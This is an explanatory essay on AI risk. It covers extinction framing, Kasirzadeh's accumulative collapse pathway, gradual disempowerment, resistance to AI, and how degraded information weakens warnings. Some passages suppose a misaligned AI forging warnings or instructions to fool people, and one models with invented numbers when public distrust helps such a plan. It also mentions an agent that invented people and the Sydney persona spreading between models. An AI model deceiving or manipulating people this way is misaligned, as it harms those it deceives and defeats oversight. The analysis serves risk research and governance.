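| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Clear after correction? |
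|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Their impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | Just short |
| Their impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | No |
| Their likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Their likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | No |

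The correction was necessary because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With the usual 5% threshold, about three or four of 69 tests would seem to show an effect by chance.

The drop of 0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction theory, and it narrowly missed the threshold after correction. The third experiment did not replicate it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts that experiment's margin of error at about 0.3 points either way, which is consistent with a small drop but not with one of 0.42. The two experiments differed, since the second included British participants and asked each person to rate only one statement of each type. The results are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people much less worried about immediate harms.

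The experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Participants also did not have to choose between the two kinds of risk, because they could rate both a ten. A minister with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with £10 million to give away, may have to choose even if they consider both risks serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

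Evidence from late 2023 is mixed on whether talk of extinction takes money and attention away from AI's present harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk concerned misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and one covered effects on society such as threats to democracy. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Ten American foundations also announced over $200 million for work focused mainly on present harms. These examples can't show how much money or attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. To find out, researchers would have to compare the budgets and agendas, over time, of many institutions that took up extinction with those of similar ones that did not.

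Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that warnings about extinction don't hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They report that concern about AI rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want governments to prevent extinction may have to talk about present harms to get people to listen.

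## How information degradation could raise the risk of extinction

Information degradation is a different kind of risk from extinction, but it could make extinction more likely, just as smoking in bed makes a house fire more likely. Li and colleagues note that slowly accumulating harms may contribute to a later catastrophe. Bad information might be one of many harms that together cause civilisation to collapse, or it might leave people less able to notice and stop a dangerous AI.

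### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh describes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive pathway, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative pathway, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which greenhouse gas emissions that each do very little harm add up to a great deal of it. Society may partly recover from individual disruptions and still become more fragile over the years.

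Kasirzadeh's argument uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. For example, suppose three power stations can each supply 100 units of electricity. If each is supplying 60 and one breaks down, the other two can supply 90 each and nobody loses power. If each is supplying 70, the other two would need to supply 105 each, so they fail as well. Kasirzadeh thinks economies, governments and armies depend on one another in a similar way, so a society could look stable until one more problem overwhelms it.

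The two pathways differ in three ways:

| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disturbance | One superintelligence | Many AI systems that each cause local problems |
| How it spreads | Rapidly, through every important part of society | Along particular links between institutions |
| How catastrophe develops | It accelerates in one direction, with nothing to hold it back | Harms interact and build up until society can no longer correct itself |

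The accumulative pathway doesn't require any AI to be superintelligent or to have a goal of its own. It builds slowly, but the final collapse could take only weeks.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a story set in 2040. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Criminals break into home networks through smart refrigerators, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.

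In one scenario, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. People can no longer rely on official documents, or even on private messages that seem to come from someone they know. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents and leaves billions of people without electricity. Financial markets collapse and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order, and governments can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse permanently.

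Polluted information makes it harder to recover from the blackout in this story, although it does not cause the blackout. For example, a power company might ask households to leave their heaters off while it restarts the grid. If half the households thought the message was a hoax and turned their heaters on, the sudden demand could shut the grid down again.

Kasirzadeh's story can't show how much difference the bad information makes. She argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but her trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off power to billions, which could be disastrous even for a healthy society. To isolate the effect of information, researchers would have to compare two versions of 2040 that differed only in how far people could trust what they read. They could do this with the computer simulations Kasirzadeh recommends for studying how AI harms interact, although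 the results would depend on the simulations' assumptions.

She answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without causing extinction or a permanent loss for humanity as a whole. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that trouble can spread quickly, but not that recovery would fail. The same connections helped scientists share their findings and companies deliver vaccines. Her reply is more convincing if every region collapses at once, because survivors of earlier collapses could often move to, or trade with, a society that was still working, and after a global collapse there might not be one.

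The other objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity a strength because it reflects how the world works and leads researchers to look for early signs of instability. But a realistic theory can still be very hard to test. She accepts that researchers need better ways to identify dangerous thresholds and calculate how risks combine. Until they have those methods, her argument is a reason to investigate the accumulative pathway but doesn't show how likely it is.

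### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future without any collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. A government that relies on workers' taxes has a reason to educate them, and its soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

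If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, those reasons to look after people would weaken. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but they would have less bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries where the government gets most of its revenue from oil and can be less answerable to citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes.

Each institution would have its own reason to replace people. A company that insisted on human managers might lose business to faster rivals, and a country that kept AI out of its army might fear its neighbours. Solving one problem could also make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies to pay every citizen an income, people could afford food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them for revenue.

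The argument about culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* comes closest to information degradation. It treats ideas, customs and stories as competitors that spread from person to person. A belief that led people to stop eating would die out with them, which has limited how harmful a successful idea could be. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to each other, an idea could keep spreading even if it destroyed the people who held it. AI could also produce new forms of propaganda faster than people learned to resist them, whereas society had years to get used to spam email.

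A pattern of behaviour can pass between AI systems through what people publish. An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users shared their conversations with Sydney and journalists wrote about it, so descriptions of it entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies would then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people could still intervene, as companies now usually modify their public models to prevent such imitation.

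Gradual disempowerment can happen even if everyone is well informed. In the imagined town, AI might report the water tests accurately while also running the businesses, drafting the laws and providing most of the residents' companionship. The residents would know how much lead was in the water but have little power to get the pipes replaced. A town could also be full of false rumours while its residents still did all the work and made all the decisions. Disempowerment and information degradation overlap when people rely on AI both to tell them what is happening and to decide what to do about it.

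Unlike a takeover, gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI to seize power, deceive anyone or disobey its owner. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares the idea with Bales's account of takeover, which distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people: by ruling over them, by making them less able to get what they want, or by becoming the main influence on humanity's future. Kulveit's account of gradual disempowerment can include the last two without any AI ruling over people. Aligning each AI with its owner's wishes would not be enough to prevent this, because the owners' decisions could add up to a result that none of them wanted.

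*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that this might begin with people who use AI assistants outcompeting people who work alone, even if the AI-assisted work reflects human values less well. For example, an advertising agency that uses AI assistants might win clients with campaigns its staff would once have rejected as manipulative. People could still change course at this stage, whereas the disempowerment that Kulveit's team fears would be permanent.

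### Whether people would resist

The main criticism of both accounts is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include feedback that worsens harm but leave out feedback that would limit it. For example, job losses caused by AI could lead to strikes, protests and laws that slow its spread.

Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when rioters destroyed threshing machines. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He thinks the skilled professionals whose jobs AI threatens may be better at organising than earlier workers. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union's worker protections might soften the shock of job losses, and China's government could restrict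 AI through its control of the economy. He therefore thinks societies are more likely to go different ways than to slide together into worldwide disempowerment.

Jedlička also argues that people may react to superintelligence before it exists. A healthy bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that superintelligence was coming could lead people to stop its development, which would make the prediction false. He calls a social upheaval caused by such expectations a "social singularity".

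Jedlička's claim that the two accounts contain only harmful feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist but think competition will defeat them. A fairer criticism is that neither account explains in enough detail when resistance would fail. Jedlička doesn't show that it would succeed, either. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that permanent loss of control remains possible. Resistance could also be dangerous, since a dispute over AI that turned into a war between nuclear powers might slow the technology but still kill billions.

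*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a reason people might not resist cultural disempowerment at all. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changed their wants, they might never feel that they had lost anything. People know when they have lost a job to AI, but someone who comes to prefer an AI companion to their old friends may think that life has improved. Boycotts and elections would do little to stop a change that most people had come to like.

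This reply is compatible with most of Jedlička's examples, since they concern jobs, and *Memetic Capture* accepts that people can recognise economic losses. But the argument is hard to test. People may seem content because AI has changed what they want or because their original wants are met. Researchers could look for evidence by asking the same people what they value over many years and comparing heavy users of AI with people who rarely use it.

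### What would have to kill the survivors

Kasirzadeh's story ends in collapse and Kulveit's account in permanent disempowerment. Either outcome could be an existential catastrophe, but people could survive either one. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step from an initial harm to a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. Proof that AI had polluted the information environment would support an early step in Kasirzadeh's story, but not the claim that the resulting collapse was permanent or killed everyone.

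| Account | Main outcome | What would have to kill the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Unrecoverable collapse | She doesn't specify, but her story includes wars and engineered pathogens |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Permanent disempowerment | AI-run businesses take the land, energy and materials that people need to live |
| Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom they quote | Extinction after people gradually hand over control | Pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination |

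If RAND is right, the wars and pathogens in Kasirzadeh's story would probably leave survivors. Bad information could make isolation less reliable as protection against disease. A town that dismissed reports of a plague as a hoax might close its roads too late, although another that distrusted all outsiders might close them early. Degraded information could greatly increase deaths, but it seems unlikely to lead every isolated community to make the same fatal mistake.

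In Kulveit's account, people could die because they could no longer afford to live. AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop making food because machines had become more profitable customers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar sequence, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to pay for basic needs. It recommends ensuring that society meets those needs, since capable AI would be so useful that it would be difficult to stop people from adopting it.

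Poverty on its own would not kill everyone, because people without money can still grow food if they have land and water. For extinction, the AI economy would have to take or ruin nearly all the land and water, and something would have to stop people from taking them back. People might also be able to survive on a very small share of a much larger economy. If AI made the world economy a hundred times bigger, 1% of its output would equal everything humanity produces today. Kulveit and colleagues say only that extinction is plausible, which is reasonable because they do not work out this step in detail.

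Critch is much more pessimistic, giving a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He places 40 of those percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Today, a factory that poisoned its workers and customers would eventually have nobody to run it or buy its goods. If machines did all the work and bought all the products, production could continue after people had died. This explains more clearly how gradual change could become lethal, but Critch's percentages are one person's judgment. His scenario also requires AI that can run an entire industrial economy without human help, which is much harder than filling the web with errors.

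### When people stop believing warnings

Information degradation could contribute to extinction even if it never caused a collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. For example, a war between major powers might not threaten humanity's survival by itself, but it could push governments to develop more dangerous weapons. The paper hypothesizes that AI's existing effects on information and on the balance of power are also risk factors. It mostly leaves out AI's benefits, so it can't show whether AI's overall effect is harmful.

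One way this could happen is that false alarms make people ignore a real one. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let *p* be the chance that an AI system is dangerous, *t* the chance of a public warning if it is dangerous, and *f* the chance of a false warning if it is safe. The chance that a system is dangerous, given that there has been a warning about it, is:

P(danger | warning) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

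Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 systems are dangerous, so *p* is 0.02, and that a dangerous system produces a warning 80% of the time. There will be 16 true warnings. The number of false warnings depends on *f*:

| Chance of a false warning about a safe system | True warnings | False warnings | Chance that a warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | About 10 | About 62% |
| 5% | 16 | 49 | About 25% |
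| 20% | 16 | 196 | About 8% |

True warnings about dangerous systems are equally frequent in every row, but they become much less convincing as false warnings multiply. Fake leaks and forged recordings could add to the false warnings, and a misaligned AI might produce some of them on purpose. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* points out that convincing fakes may also lower trust in authentic videos. *Real Fakes* argues that fakes can undermine the grounds even for a true belief, so an official who believed a genuine leak might have no good way to convince a sceptical colleague.

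An 8% chance of danger would still be a very good reason to investigate if the danger were extinction, but a government may receive more warnings than it can investigate. Suppose 16 of the warnings concern dangerous systems, and the government can investigate only 50 warnings and can't tell which are most serious. With 26 warnings in total, it can examine all 16 dangerous systems, but with 212 it can expect to examine only about four of them.

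Independent confirmation would help, but copies of the same leak would not count. With the 20% false-warning rate, a second independent warning about the same system would raise the chance that it is dangerous from about 8% to 25%, and a third would raise it to 57%. Waiting for three warnings would be risky because a dangerous system would produce all three only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%).

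Public confusion might matter less to people who monitor AI systems directly. The AISI staff who caught the agent that invented people relied on data from their own network, which fake news elsewhere could not have changed. Public trust would matter more if engineers found a danger but their company refused to act, because the engineers would have to convince politicians, journalists or voters, who could not inspect the system themselves.

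Governments also need reliable information to cooperate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn that an AI arms race could discourage safety precautions and make international agreements harder to reach. If neither of two rival countries can tell whether the other has paused a project, both have a reason to continue. Inspecting data centres or measuring their electricity use could reassure them even if they don't believe each other's announcements.

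Bad information could also make people too cautious about AI. A fake video of robots killing civilians might persuade voters to support a ban on advanced systems. If the ban worked, it could still reduce the risk of extinction.

### When distrust gets in an AI's way

Widespread distrust could also hinder a misaligned AI that needed people's help, because people who doubted a real warning might also doubt a forged instruction. Officers as sceptical as Stanislav Petrov was in 1983 would be harder to trick into starting a war.

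Another invented example shows how the two effects could balance. Suppose an AI's plan works only if every person it contacts obeys a forged message and the public ignores a genuine warning. Each person obeys 90% of the time in a trusting society and 60% of the time in a distrustful one. The public ignores the warning 20% of the time in the trusting society and 90% of the time in the distrustful one.

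| People the AI must fool | Chance the plan works in a trusting society | Chance it works in a distrustful society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 54% |
| 3 | About 15% | About 19% |
| 4 | About 13% | About 12% |
| 10 | About 7% | About 0.5% |

With these numbers, distrust helps the AI if it has to fool three people or fewer and hinders it if it has to fool four or more. Real people's decisions would not be independent, since one suspicious person could alert the rest. An AI could also avoid the problem by paying people for work that looks honest or by breaking into computers. If people ignored warnings but still trusted their AI assistants' instructions, a misaligned assistant could benefit from both.

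The net effect of information degradation on extinction risk is uncertain, because it could make a dangerous AI harder to expose but also make people harder to deceive. Better ways of checking information would avoid this trade-off, because they would help people believe real warnings and reject forged instructions.

### Monitoring both kinds of risk

Kasirzadeh thinks the two pathways need different kinds of oversight. For the decisive pathway, she recommends central controls like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for developing it and a coordinated emergency response. For the accumulative pathway, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for problems that could spread from bank to bank. She would combine the two approaches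 in a single system.

The case for combining them is that separate regulators could miss a danger that crosses their boundaries. An electricity regulator might notice the grid becoming less stable, and a media regulator might notice a rise in fake emergency messages. Neither would necessarily realise that households might ignore genuine instructions during a blackout. This would be worth knowing even if the blackout could never threaten humanity's survival.

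A large network would also produce false alarms. If 50 bodies each had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any month, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would do so in about 40% of months. The central body could ask a second regulator to check each alarm against separate evidence, but there might not be much time for this if an AI were acting quickly. The central body could reserve immediate action for alarms about the most capable systems and wait for a second opinion on slower problems, such as a decline in local reporting.
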